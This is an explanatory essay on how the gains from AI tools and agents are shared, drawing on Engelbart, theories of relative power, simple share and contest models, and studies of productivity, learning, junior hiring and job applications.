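# Sharing the gains from AI amplification so that one person's empowerment does not cost others

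## When one person's gain costs another

Amplification is an increase, through artificial intelligence (AI) or another tool, in what a person or group can understand, influence or judge well. Writing, spreadsheets and search engines all amplify people in this sense. Much of the gain harms nobody. A student who finally follows a proof with the help of an AI tutor takes nothing from other students. But if that student then uses the tutor to win the only scholarship, somebody else goes without it. Political theorists, economists and AI researchers have all worked on parts of this problem, which is to tell when one person's amplification harms another, measure the harm, and find rules or institutions that could limit it without giving up the gains.

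### Engelbart's clerk and its successors

The idea of augmenting people's intellect is much older than current AI. Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave the classic statement of it in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He defined it as increasing people's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their own needs, and find solutions. This includes working faster and solving problems that used to look insoluble. He thought people were already greatly augmented by artifacts, language, methods and training, and he wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with those means.

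His example is an architect who works at a large screen with a computer called the "clerk". The architect enters an excavation, a slab floor and some walls, and the clerk redraws the hillside, looks up catalogue data and traces the future occupants' daily movements to find where the building will be congested. The finished design goes onto a tape. Another architect, the builder or the client can load it, explore the reasoning behind the design and add notes.

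Engelbart argued for augmenting people on behalf of society at large, whose problem-solving capability he thought was possibly its most important resource. He proposed starting with computer programmers and gave nine reasons, including that their problems suit experiments, their results are easy to test, they already work with computers, and better programming tools would speed up the research itself. None of the nine concerns the people who would get the tools later, or never. That omission was fair in a proposal to start with a group of four to six people, but it is harder to excuse at today's scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, cites an estimate of over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone.

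The clerk mostly drew, calculated and retrieved information on request. Current AI systems also draft arguments, programs and plans. They accept ordinary language, so users need far less of the training that Engelbart counted among his four means. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AI could improve decision-making because it can think far more cheaply and quickly than people and can make knowledge available outside the expert communities that now hold it. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps on someone's behalf, can also send letters and compare offers.

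At that point, the word "amplification" fits less well. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) points out that when machines do virtually all of the cognitive work, there is in the limit no human left to augment. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. Its index of amplification cannot rise above zero while the joint performance of human and AI is just the AI's output. The index became positive only after the model included a term, αQ<sub>H</sub>Q<sub>A</sub>, that multiplies the human's capability (Q<sub>H</sub>) by the AI's (Q<sub>A</sub>) and is therefore zero if the human contributes nothing.

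This seems right for understanding but wrong for influence. Nobody comes to understand a contract because an assistant has read it. But if an agent sends a thousand well-targeted letters to a planning office, its owner gains influence over the office even without reading any of them. People can therefore gain influence without improving their understanding or judgement.

### Three kinds of gain

Understanding is the easiest gain to share. When the client loads the architect's tape, the architect still knows everything on it, and the client's notes may improve the design for both of them. Copying may, however, lower the price of that knowledge. The IMF's *A Place for Human Talent in the AI Age* (2025) describes creative tools that let amateurs experiment and get feedback, and notes that narrowing the gap in performance may also devalue exceptional skill. An exceptional musician still plays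 as well as before, but more people play at a similar level. People can also keep what they understand to themselves, and they have reason to do so where knowledge is a positional good, one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have.

Influence is the ability to affect what happens, including what other people decide. Plenty of it is harmless, but influence over a decision with only one outcome is rival. A town elects one mayor and a committee adopts one budget, so the more closely the outcome follows one person's wishes, the less it can reflect the wishes of anyone who wanted something else.

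Wisdom here means judging well: seeing which options are worth taking, what could go wrong and when to stop. It usually helps other people, because many of them live with the results of decisions they did not make. Forethought hopes, for example, that key decision-makers will avoid catastrophic unforced errors, and if a finance minister avoids one, the whole country benefits. But better judgement can also help a burglar choose which houses to rob. If we defined wisdom to include good ends, it would help others by definition, but an AI adviser could still improve someone's choice of means without changing their ends. Not every tool that gives advice improves judgement, either. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* distinguishes handing over routine computation, which frees a person for harder thinking, from handing over evaluation itself, which risks eroding the capability that made the help useful.

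### Absolute and relative, power to and power over

An absolute gain means being able to do more than before, while a relative gain means being able to do more than others. Two people can both make absolute gains while one falls behind the other, and scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether that should worry the one who falls behind. *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read, 2012) cites the realist Robert Gilpin's view that two states may both grow richer, but one state's gain of power must be another's loss because power is always relative. According to course material from the Open University, the reasoning is that states have to look after their own security and each fears what the other will do with its new capabilities, so even large gains for both may not bring them to cooperate.

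It is less clear how far that fear should reach. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, noted that scholars generally traced the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want, and recast the problem in a simple game-theoretic model. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Snidal defended his result that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, while Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument.

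A related distinction is between power to, the ability to achieve one's own ends, and power over, the ability to determine what others can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) associates Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt with power to, and Max Weber and Robert Dahl with power over. Read finds both in Hobbes. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a person's power as the present means to obtain some future good, which doesn't require anyone else to lose. In *Elements of Law*, he treats power as only the excess of one person's power over another's, because equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. Read explains that the first definition describes power in general, while the second describes what happens under scarcity, where trust and enforceable law are weak. Whether one person's gain comes at another's expense, with or without an AI assistant,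 then depends on what good that person is after and how they pursue it.

Power over others does not always harm them. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays which position, with the team's consent and for its good. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers the players. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over others.

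A designer who wants an AI system to protect human power has to decide which kinds of power to count. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from "power to", the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, and proposes an AI that softly maximises an aggregate of this power across people. The paper acknowledges that such an AI might redistribute power from some humans to others. It does not investigate one human's capability to influence what another can attain, where much of the cost to others would appear.

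### A committee of ten

Suppose a group of ten equals has one decision to make. Each member has a weight of 1, and a member's share of influence is their weight divided by the total, so everyone starts with 10%. An AI assistant then doubles one member's weight by improving her papers and anticipating her colleagues' objections. The total rises to 11, so she holds 2/11, or 18.2%, and each of the other nine holds 1/11, or 9.1%. If the assistant instead doubles everyone's weight, the total is 20 and each member holds 2/20, which is still 10%.

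| Members whose weight doubles | Share of each of them | Share of each other member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 10% | – |

The first member to double gains 8.2 percentage points, while each colleague loses only 0.9, which may be too little for anyone to object to. The loss grows for those who wait. Once nine members have doubled, the last one's share has fallen to 5.3%, roughly half of what it was, though that member has done nothing differently. When the last member gives in and doubles too, all ten return to their original shares, but they are now paying for ten assistants.

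Each of the other members also loses less in a larger group. One member's doubling cuts the other's share from 50% to 33.3% on a committee of two, but on a committee of a hundred it cuts each of the others' shares only from 1% to 0.99%. This resembles Snidal's result, although his model concerns states and works differently.

These figures hold only if the decision is fixed, the members want different things and nothing else changes. Suppose instead that the amplified member finds a budget that all ten prefer to every existing proposal. Her colleagues then have smaller shares but a better outcome. According to the reference entry *collective and distributive power*, the sociologist Talcott Parsons distinguished distributive power, which is fixed in amount so that one party can gain it only if another loses it, from collective power, which people gain jointly by cooperating.

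On that summary, however, the partners in Parsons's collective power gain it over a third party. Doubling everyone's weight changes nothing inside the committee, but ten better-briefed members may well extract more from a supplier. Read finds the same pattern in Machiavelli, for whom the Senate and people of Rome could gain power together only by conquering somebody else. When someone claims that an AI tool benefits everyone, it is worth asking whether "everyone" includes people outside the group that uses it.

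Percentages may also be the wrong way to describe power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Iris Marion Young denied that power is something people hold in larger or smaller amounts. She saw it as a relation that exists only in action and depends on the institutions around it. Shares make sense on the committee because its rules settle who sits there and what they decide. But shares leave out the influence of whoever drew up the agenda and kept an awkward item off it, a form of power that Read traces through the work of Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. The committee is a good model of a vote or a budget, but a poor one of the relation between a landlord and a tenant.

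An externality is an effect of someone's action on people who had no part in choosing it. Carbon emissions are the standard example, and *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* notes that market prices may not reflect them until a state intervenes, for instance with a carbon tax. Engelbart's architect considers a smaller externality when he checks whether glare from his windows could blind a driver, who has no say in the design. His computer clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The computer makes such harm easy to find, but the architect has to think of checking for it.

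### Compared with what?

Whether one person's gain costs another depends on the baseline used to judge the other's position, and different baselines can give opposite answers. Read shows how much the baseline can matter. Dahl defined A's power over B as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The definition is neutral about whether B suffers. But Read argues that nearly everyone in the debate assumed B would otherwise have done what B preferred or what was in B's interest, and this assumption implied that A's power always came at B's expense.

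Whether one person's use of an AI tool leaves another worse off can be judged against three baselines: the situation before the tool, what would have happened without it, and equal sharing of it. Suppose two translators in one town, Ada and Ben, each earn 100 in the first year. Ada then gets an AI system that Ben cannot afford, and in the second year Ben earns 110. He would have earned 110 without the tool too, because demand in the town was rising anyway and Ada's extra work came from clients he would never have served. If the two had shared the tool equally, he would have earned 125.

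Ben earns 10 more than he did the year before. He earns the same as he would have without the tool, and 15 less than he would under equal sharing. But if Ada had used the tool to take some of his clients, and he would have earned 120 without the tool, it would have cost him 10 even though his income rose that year.

The situation before the tool is the easiest baseline to observe, but using it means attributing every other change since then to the tool. Showing what the tool caused requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which researchers can only estimate, for example from a comparison group. A baseline of equal sharing supports a different complaint, that the distribution is unfair even if nobody is worse off, which depends on a theory of justice.

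"Without the tool" can mean that one person gives it up or that everyone does. Once all ten committee members have used the assistant to double their weight, any member who gave it up alone would drop from 10% of the total to 5.3%. If all ten gave it up together, each would still have 10%. A survey that asked each member what the assistant was worth would get ten honest answers of 4.7 points, even though the assistant had not increased anyone's share.

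One person's gain does not by itself harm others, so any claim that it does should explain how. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this standard to the largest claims about concentrated power, arguing that anyone who predicts catastrophe should explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. Five routes from gain to loss recur. The first is competition, as when one job applicant's better performance lowers the other applicants' chances. The second is bargaining, where the side with the better AI agent can take more of a surplus that both sides created. The third is domination, which begins when someone's power to interfere in other people's lives grows beyond any check on it, even if that person never uses it. The fourth is misuse or poor judgement, because a person who can do more can also do more damage, on purpose or by mistake. The fifth is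 harm to bystanders, whose options an assistant can unintentionally close off if it attends only to its user's aims. Some researchers measure this last loss by how much information a bystander's actions still carry about what happens next.

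## Who gains most from working with AI

Suppose one worker writes 10 reports a month and a colleague writes 20. If an AI tool adds 10 reports to each worker's monthly output, they write 20 and 30. The colleague is still 10 ahead, but now writes 1.5 times as many reports instead of twice as many. If the tool doubles each worker's output, they write 20 and 40. The colleague still writes twice as many, but the gap grows to 20.

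Whether the ratio or the difference between workers' output matters depends on what the output is for. If influence is a share of the total, as on the committee of ten, only the ratio matters. The weaker worker's share rises from 33% to 40% with the first tool and stays at 33% with the second. If each report earns a fee, the second tool doubles the difference in income. People who disagree about whether AI is an equaliser may just be using different measures, some the ratio and others the difference.

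Real tools seldom fit either pattern exactly. A tool that does most of the job by itself brings both workers closer to its own level, which shrinks both the gap and the ratio between them. A tool that gives advice of mixed quality can increase both, because it helps the worker who spots the bad advice and hurts the one who follows it.

### Where weaker workers catch up

Most early experiments found that weaker workers gained more from AI. Noy and Zhang (2023) ran one of the first, an online experiment with 444 college-educated professionals. According to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), access to ChatGPT raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread around their average) and cut the time they took by about 0.83 standard deviations. People who had performed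 worse without ChatGPT gained more.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support staff at a company that sells business software. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States. The company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested replies during live chats. Staff could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Only two trainers ran the introductory sessions, so members of the same team got the assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. This let the researchers compare the change in each person's results with the change among colleagues who didn't have the assistant yet.

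Staff solved 15% more problems per hour on average with the assistant. Those whose earlier performance was in the bottom fifth solved 36% more. The top fifth showed no significant change in problems solved per hour, and their success rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as staff with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

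Much of this is probably because the developer trained the assistant to give extra weight to chats by top performers. Weaker staff received suggestions that resembled what the best staff would have written. The best staff, whose chats supplied the examples, had little to learn from the suggestions and got no measurable gain in productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also worry that if top performers come to rely on the suggestions, future versions will have fewer original solutions to learn from. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, had less encouraging results. AI improved the conversations but not the rate at which staff solved problems, and it disrupted the work of top performers.

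These workers all had similar jobs, so comparing them misses much of the inequality in society as a whole. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education. Each received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Unfinished degrees are common in Argentina, so the lower-education group included people who had completed less than half of a degree.

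Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations above the less educated group. An assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which cut the gap to 0.139. The more educated participants still used the assistant somewhat more effectively, for instance by writing more detailed prompts. The task took about 20 minutes and required no specialist knowledge, so the results are only weak evidence about jobs that require it.

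### When better judgement pays more

In Kenya, a broadly similar tool had the opposite effect. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a five-month field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs, some of whom got a business assistant based on GPT-4. The published version reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two report writers changed by the same percentages, they would end up at 9 and 23, a ratio of almost 2.6. The two groups of entrepreneurs chose to follow different advice, and differences in their questions or in the assistant's answers do not seem to explain the uneven results.

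Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, explain who gains most from AI by distinguishing prediction from judgement. In decision theory, prediction means assigning probabilities to outcomes, while judgement means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be. A forecast may give a 30% chance of rain, but a farmer still has to decide how much wet hay would matter. Where workers differ mainly in how well they predict, AI replaces that skill and the weaker ones catch up. Better judges can do more with the same predictions, so AI helps them more where workers differ in judgement.

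A made-up example shows how AI can widen a gap. Two managers can each afford to assess 10 proposals a year, and one makes the right choice on 8, the other on 6. If cheap AI forecasts let each of them assess 100 with the same accuracy, they make 80 and 60 right choices. The gap between them grows from 2 to 20, although the ratio stays the same.

Agrawal and colleagues cite the customer-support study as evidence about prediction. Their evidence about judgement includes a university debating competition in which AI made stronger debaters 12% more likely to win and hardly changed the results of weaker ones. The magazine later removed the article's references to a study of AI and scientific discovery that MIT had said it had no confidence in. This leaves rather little evidence for the part of the argument about judgement.

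The theory is also hard to test if we decide which jobs need judgement only after seeing who gained. Support staff use judgement too, for instance when they choose between a quick answer and a slower diagnosis. The Kenyan evidence is a better test, because the difference in gains apparently arose when people chose which advice to follow. Even that choice doesn't fully separate judgement from prediction, since knowing that a discount won't work in one's own shop is partly a prediction.

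Agrawal and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries. Wages in Indian call centres and back offices might rise relative to American ones, while work that needs judgement could concentrate in places that already have many skilled people and strong research institutions. The support study fits the first possibility, since most of the staff who gained worked outside the United States and the assistant improved their English. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, so they could not tell whether the staff or the company kept the benefit.

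Who gains also depends on how an employer divides the work between people and AI. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,144 customers and 40 salespeople, in which a chatbot did the routine work for some of the salespeople and filtered out customers who weren't interested. Less skilled salespeople were then left with mostly difficult customers, worked more slowly and reported stress. Skilled ones worked as fast as before or faster, and enjoyed the job more. A novice who could gain from an assistant that helps with hard cases could therefore still lose from one that takes over the easy ones.

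### From assistants to agents

An AI agent can take over many more of the easy steps than a tool that suggests the next sentence, so agents may not narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers as such tools did in customer support. Programming has the most evidence on this, because programmers have moved from autocomplete to interactive agents to autonomous agents within a few years.

Autocomplete helped beginners most. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks on average with an early coding assistant, and the less experienced gained more. MIT Sloan reports that more senior developers gained only 8% to 13%.

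The little evidence on AI agents suggests that experienced workers may gain more. Cursor, which sells a coding tool with autocomplete and an agent, reports that junior developers are more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions and senior developers are more likely to accept the agent's code. The RDEL newsletter's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* adds that 6.6 more years of experience went with a 6% higher acceptance rate. Weekly code merges rose by 39% in 24 organisations with access to the agent, compared with 8 without it. But developers who accept more code do not necessarily produce more, and the 39% is an average for whole organisations, so gains could differ widely within them.

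*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used a trained classifier to identify AI-generated Python functions. According to Cruces and colleagues, the study's data on more than 160,000 developers show gains mainly for experienced developers and little sign of any for those early in their careers. This counts against the idea that AI narrows the gap between the two groups, although the classifier detects all AI-written code, not just code written by agents.

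Experience has not always helped people gain from AI, either. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a randomised study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 19% on their own projects, even though the developers believed they had worked faster. The study used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's.

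Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared three generations of AI coding tools using data on more than 100,000 developers. Coding activity rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% when developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% when they had autonomous agents as well. Yet they started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases, as MIT Sloan reports. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25, so extra AI effort achieves little once human effort runs short.

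This could matter for inequality too. In a standard economic formula with that elasticity and equal weights, output is

Y = (½A<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

where A is AI effort and H is human effort. Compare a person who contributes H = 1 with one who contributes H = 2. With A = 1, they produce 1 and about 1.21. With unlimited AI effort, they produce about 1.26 and 2.52. While AI effort was scarce, it held back the stronger person more, so most of the difference between them didn't show. Once it is abundant, the stronger person produces twice as much.

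The equal weights are only an illustration, and Demirer and colleagues did not estimate differences between people. But the calculation suggests that agents will narrow the gap between workers only as far as they can replace human effort. If agents also take over reviewing and releasing software, the gap could shrink again, and less of the result would come from either person.

None of these studies gave autonomous agents to a random group of workers and compared their gains by earlier skill, so there is no direct test yet. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review that also covers medicine and customer support, concludes that there is no stable positive effect across settings and that results depend on how efficient the user already was. It is unclear whether agents also narrow the gap between less and more skilled workers, though in programming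 the evidence suggests that experienced people gain more.

### What people can do without the AI

A person who produces more with AI has not necessarily learned anything. Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest without AI. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the standard chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without it. Students with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems, and the hints largely prevented the drop in test scores.

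Support staff in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues did learn. When the assistant broke down, staff who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they had it. Those who had followed its suggestions most closely improved most, while those who had usually ignored them didn't improve. The estimate is rough because outages were rare and the researchers could measure only the length of chats. One likely reason that copying helped the support staff but hurt the students is that staff who send a suggested reply see how the customer reacts, so they find out what works. A student who copies an answer can skip the reasoning that the test will require.

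Cruces and colleagues also took the assistant away and asked participants about the business problem they had just solved. People who had used AI did no worse than the others. Lower-education users did slightly better, by 0.171 standard deviations, but remained 0.200 behind more educated users. Heavy use of AI went with strong results on the main task even among people who put in little effort. On the follow-up, only those who combined heavy use with sustained effort did much better. Participants chose their own level of effort, so this doesn't prove that effort made the difference. They answered the follow-up straight after the task, so the study didn't test what they remembered later.

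Agents make it easier to skip the effort of understanding code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had programmers write code with or without an agent, answer questions about it, and then extend it without an agent. Agents helped with writing the code, but their users understood it less well and were not better prepared to extend it. Users who pasted in prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand least. They knew their understanding was weaker but preferred the agents because they were quick and easy to use.

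This may be a reasonable trade for a senior programmer. But a beginner who makes it every day could stay a beginner, and would then fall behind even if the agent had closed the gap in output at first.

### Young people looking for work

Productivity studies compare people who already have the work, so they leave out anyone the tool keeps from being hired. If a support centre has 115 staff and each becomes 15% more productive, 100 of them can handle the same number of customers. The centre may instead take on more customers, or hire more novices now that novices do better. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond mention the second possibility, and also that firms may develop systems to replace the staff altogether.

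Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, look for job losses from AI in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They find no widespread losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI (the top two fifths) fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, while employment in other occupations grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

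Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly cut hiring of young people in these occupations, without letting more of them go. The decline is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it to complement their own work, employment of people over 40 has grown slightly faster. The researchers suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and complements knowledge from practice. This is hard to reconcile with the support study, in which an AI assistant passed on the practical habits of experienced staff to novices. If AI can also supply practical knowledge, experience may protect older workers less in future.

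Remote work is the main rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely jobs that people can do from home. Firms hire juniors partly as an investment, expecting them to learn and become productive seniors. Working from home can slow that learning and make supervision harder, so firms have less reason to hire juniors, with or without AI.

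Lambert and Schindler tested this on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a similar fall in the junior share of new hires when examined alone, of around 5 percentage points for a large difference in exposure. When they put both into one model, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero. Fortune (2026) reported from the same research that entry-level hiring had fallen by 14% to 29%, depending on the country, while senior hiring had risen by 5% to 21%.

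The timing fits remote work too. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes an August 2026 working paper by the economist Joshua Mask that likewise finds no consistent harm in AI-exposed occupations.

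Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of this. They argue that by late 2022 the exposed occupations had lost only their extra gains from the pandemic, and that the decline then continued for more than three years. In their payroll data, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and by about 15 after they controlled for remote work. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller or receptionist. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires, so differences between the two teams' data may account for much of the disagreement.

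Two other results give more reason for caution. Controlling for how many workers in an occupation have a degree cuts the 18 points to 9. Something else might be hurting graduates' jobs, or AI might be replacing what graduates know, in which case the control removes part of the effect being measured. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also only 2.2 points in a national survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data.

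Young people in occupations exposed to AI are worse off than their peers in other occupations, and fewer of them are employed than in 2022, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures do not establish that AI caused this. Remote work probably explains some of the decline. AI and remote work may also have combined to cause it, since Forked Lightning argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks that machines could take over.

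### Who uses the tools

These gains depend on who has the tool and uses it. Even a tool that narrows gaps among its users can widen the gap between workers if the stronger ones get it first. If one worker writes 10 reports, a colleague writes 20, and only the colleague gets a tool that adds 10, the colleague goes from writing twice as many reports as the other worker to three times as many.

In the support study, who got the assistant depended on the company's budget and its managers. The company stopped adding people when it reached the number in its contract, and staff who already had somewhat better results were more likely to be included. MIT Sloan reports that inexperienced developers used the first coding assistant more eagerly than experienced ones, which helped them catch up.

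Agents have so far spread less evenly. Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026. *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Researchers with typically male names used agents twice as often as those with typically female names, and researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use them. The respondents share a profession and broadly similar training, so the gaps between professions or countries could well be larger.

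Daniotti and colleagues warn that uneven uptake of coding tools could widen gaps in skill and income. Wider access would help but may not be enough, since the Kenyan entrepreneurs who did worse had the same assistant as those who seem to have done better.

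## Contests for jobs, places and attention

An AI tool can help two job applicants equally, but if they want the same job, only one of them can get it. The economist Fred Hirsch described this kind of competition in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the term "positional good". Hirsch never clearly defined the term, but *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. His examples include Old Master paintings, leadership jobs and access to the seashore, which stays limited even as economic growth lets more people afford a house there.

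People get such goods by ranking above others, usually in money or qualifications. If three attractive jobs are open, the three best-qualified applicants get them, and the fourth gets none, even if she is better qualified than last year's winners. Hirsch compared this to an obstacle course that keeps getting longer. As more people study for more years, each needs more education to get the same job. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977) illustrates his argument with a man at the circus who stands on tiptoe to see better but loses his advantage when everyone else does the same.

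Philosophers now more often use "positional goods" to mean the things people compete with, such as education, than the things they compete for, such as jobs. Tyssedal thinks the second meaning, which was Hirsch's, is more basic. A degree loses value when everyone has one mainly because the jobs it leads to are in short supply.

Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, describes positional externalities, the losses that one person's improvement causes to others by lowering their relative position. He asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000, and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people choose the smaller house, but most would take four weeks' holiday where others get six over two weeks where others get one. Frank concludes that people spend too much on houses and take too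 little leisure, much as rival countries spend too much on weapons. A family that spends less on housing than others in its area may have to send its children to worse schools, so he doesn't think envy is the main cause.

### Two rivals and a tool

Economists often describe such competition with a model by Gordon Tullock. Suppose Ann and Bob compete for a prize worth 100. Each decides how much effort to spend, measured in the same units as the prize, and neither gets that effort back. Ann's chance of winning is her weighted effort divided by the total weighted effort:

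w<sub>A</sub>x<sub>A</sub> / (w<sub>A</sub>x<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>x<sub>B</sub>)

Here x is effort and w is its effectiveness. If w is 1 for both people, each does best by spending 25. Each then has an even chance of winning, worth 50, and nets 25. Ann would net less if she alone changed her effort. For example, she would net about 24.4 if she spent 20 and about 24.5 if she spent 30.

Now an AI tool triples Ann's effectiveness. Each rival keeps adding effort until one more unit adds one unit of expected prize. For Ann this means 300x<sub>B</sub> / (3x<sub>A</sub> + x<sub>B</sub>)² = 1, and for Bob 300x<sub>A</sub> / (3x<sub>A</sub> + x<sub>B</sub>)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if Ann and Bob spend the same amount, 18.75. Ann wins three times out of four, so her expected net gain is 75 − 18.75 = 56.25, and Bob's is 25 − 18.75 = 6.25.

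If Bob gets the tool too, the two threes cancel out. Each again spends 25 and nets 25, less whatever the tool costs. At a price of 5, the results are as follows, with Ann's first:

| | Bob does without | Bob buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann does without | 25 and 25 | 6.25 and 51.25 |
| Ann buys | 51.25 and 6.25 | 20 and 20 |

Ann does better if she buys the tool, whether or not Bob buys it. If he doesn't, she gets 51.25 instead of 25, and if he does, she gets 20 instead of 6.25. The same is true of Bob, so they both buy it and get 20 each, although they would get 25 each if neither had it.

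A seller could charge much more for the tool. Buying remains the best choice for both rivals at any price below 18.75, so at a price of 18 they would both still buy and net only 7 each. Sharing the tool also increases wasted effort. When only Ann has it, both rivals try less hard and together spend 37.5 on the contest instead of 50. Giving it to Bob too makes the contest fair again but raises their combined spending back to 50. The waste grows with the number of rivals. Ten equal rivals would each spend 9 and net 1, so 90 of the 100 would be spent on competing.

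The model assumes that people use the time the tool saves them to compete harder. If more work stops improving an application past some point, they might just finish sooner. The model also leaves out employers' interest in finding the best worker, who may not have written the best letter.

### When anyone can write a good application

A tailored application helps an employer choose if good workers find it easier to write than weak ones do. Economists call such an application a signal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs, 2.7 million applications and 212,000 workers between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well proposals fitted the job, from 0 to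 18, and click records to estimate how long workers spent on each application.

Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on a proposal raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, the same increase in score helped only as much as bidding about $15 less, and the score no longer predicted how well the job went. The platform had added its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

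Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because employers relied more on price and the most able workers tended to charge more. Workers as a group lost about 4% of their surplus (what they gain from the market after their costs), while employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires.

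These results simulate an extreme case, since real employers still paid some attention to proposals in 2024. The model's measure of ability also comes from how workers bid and how much effort they put into applying, so it would miss a brilliant programmer who hates writing applications.

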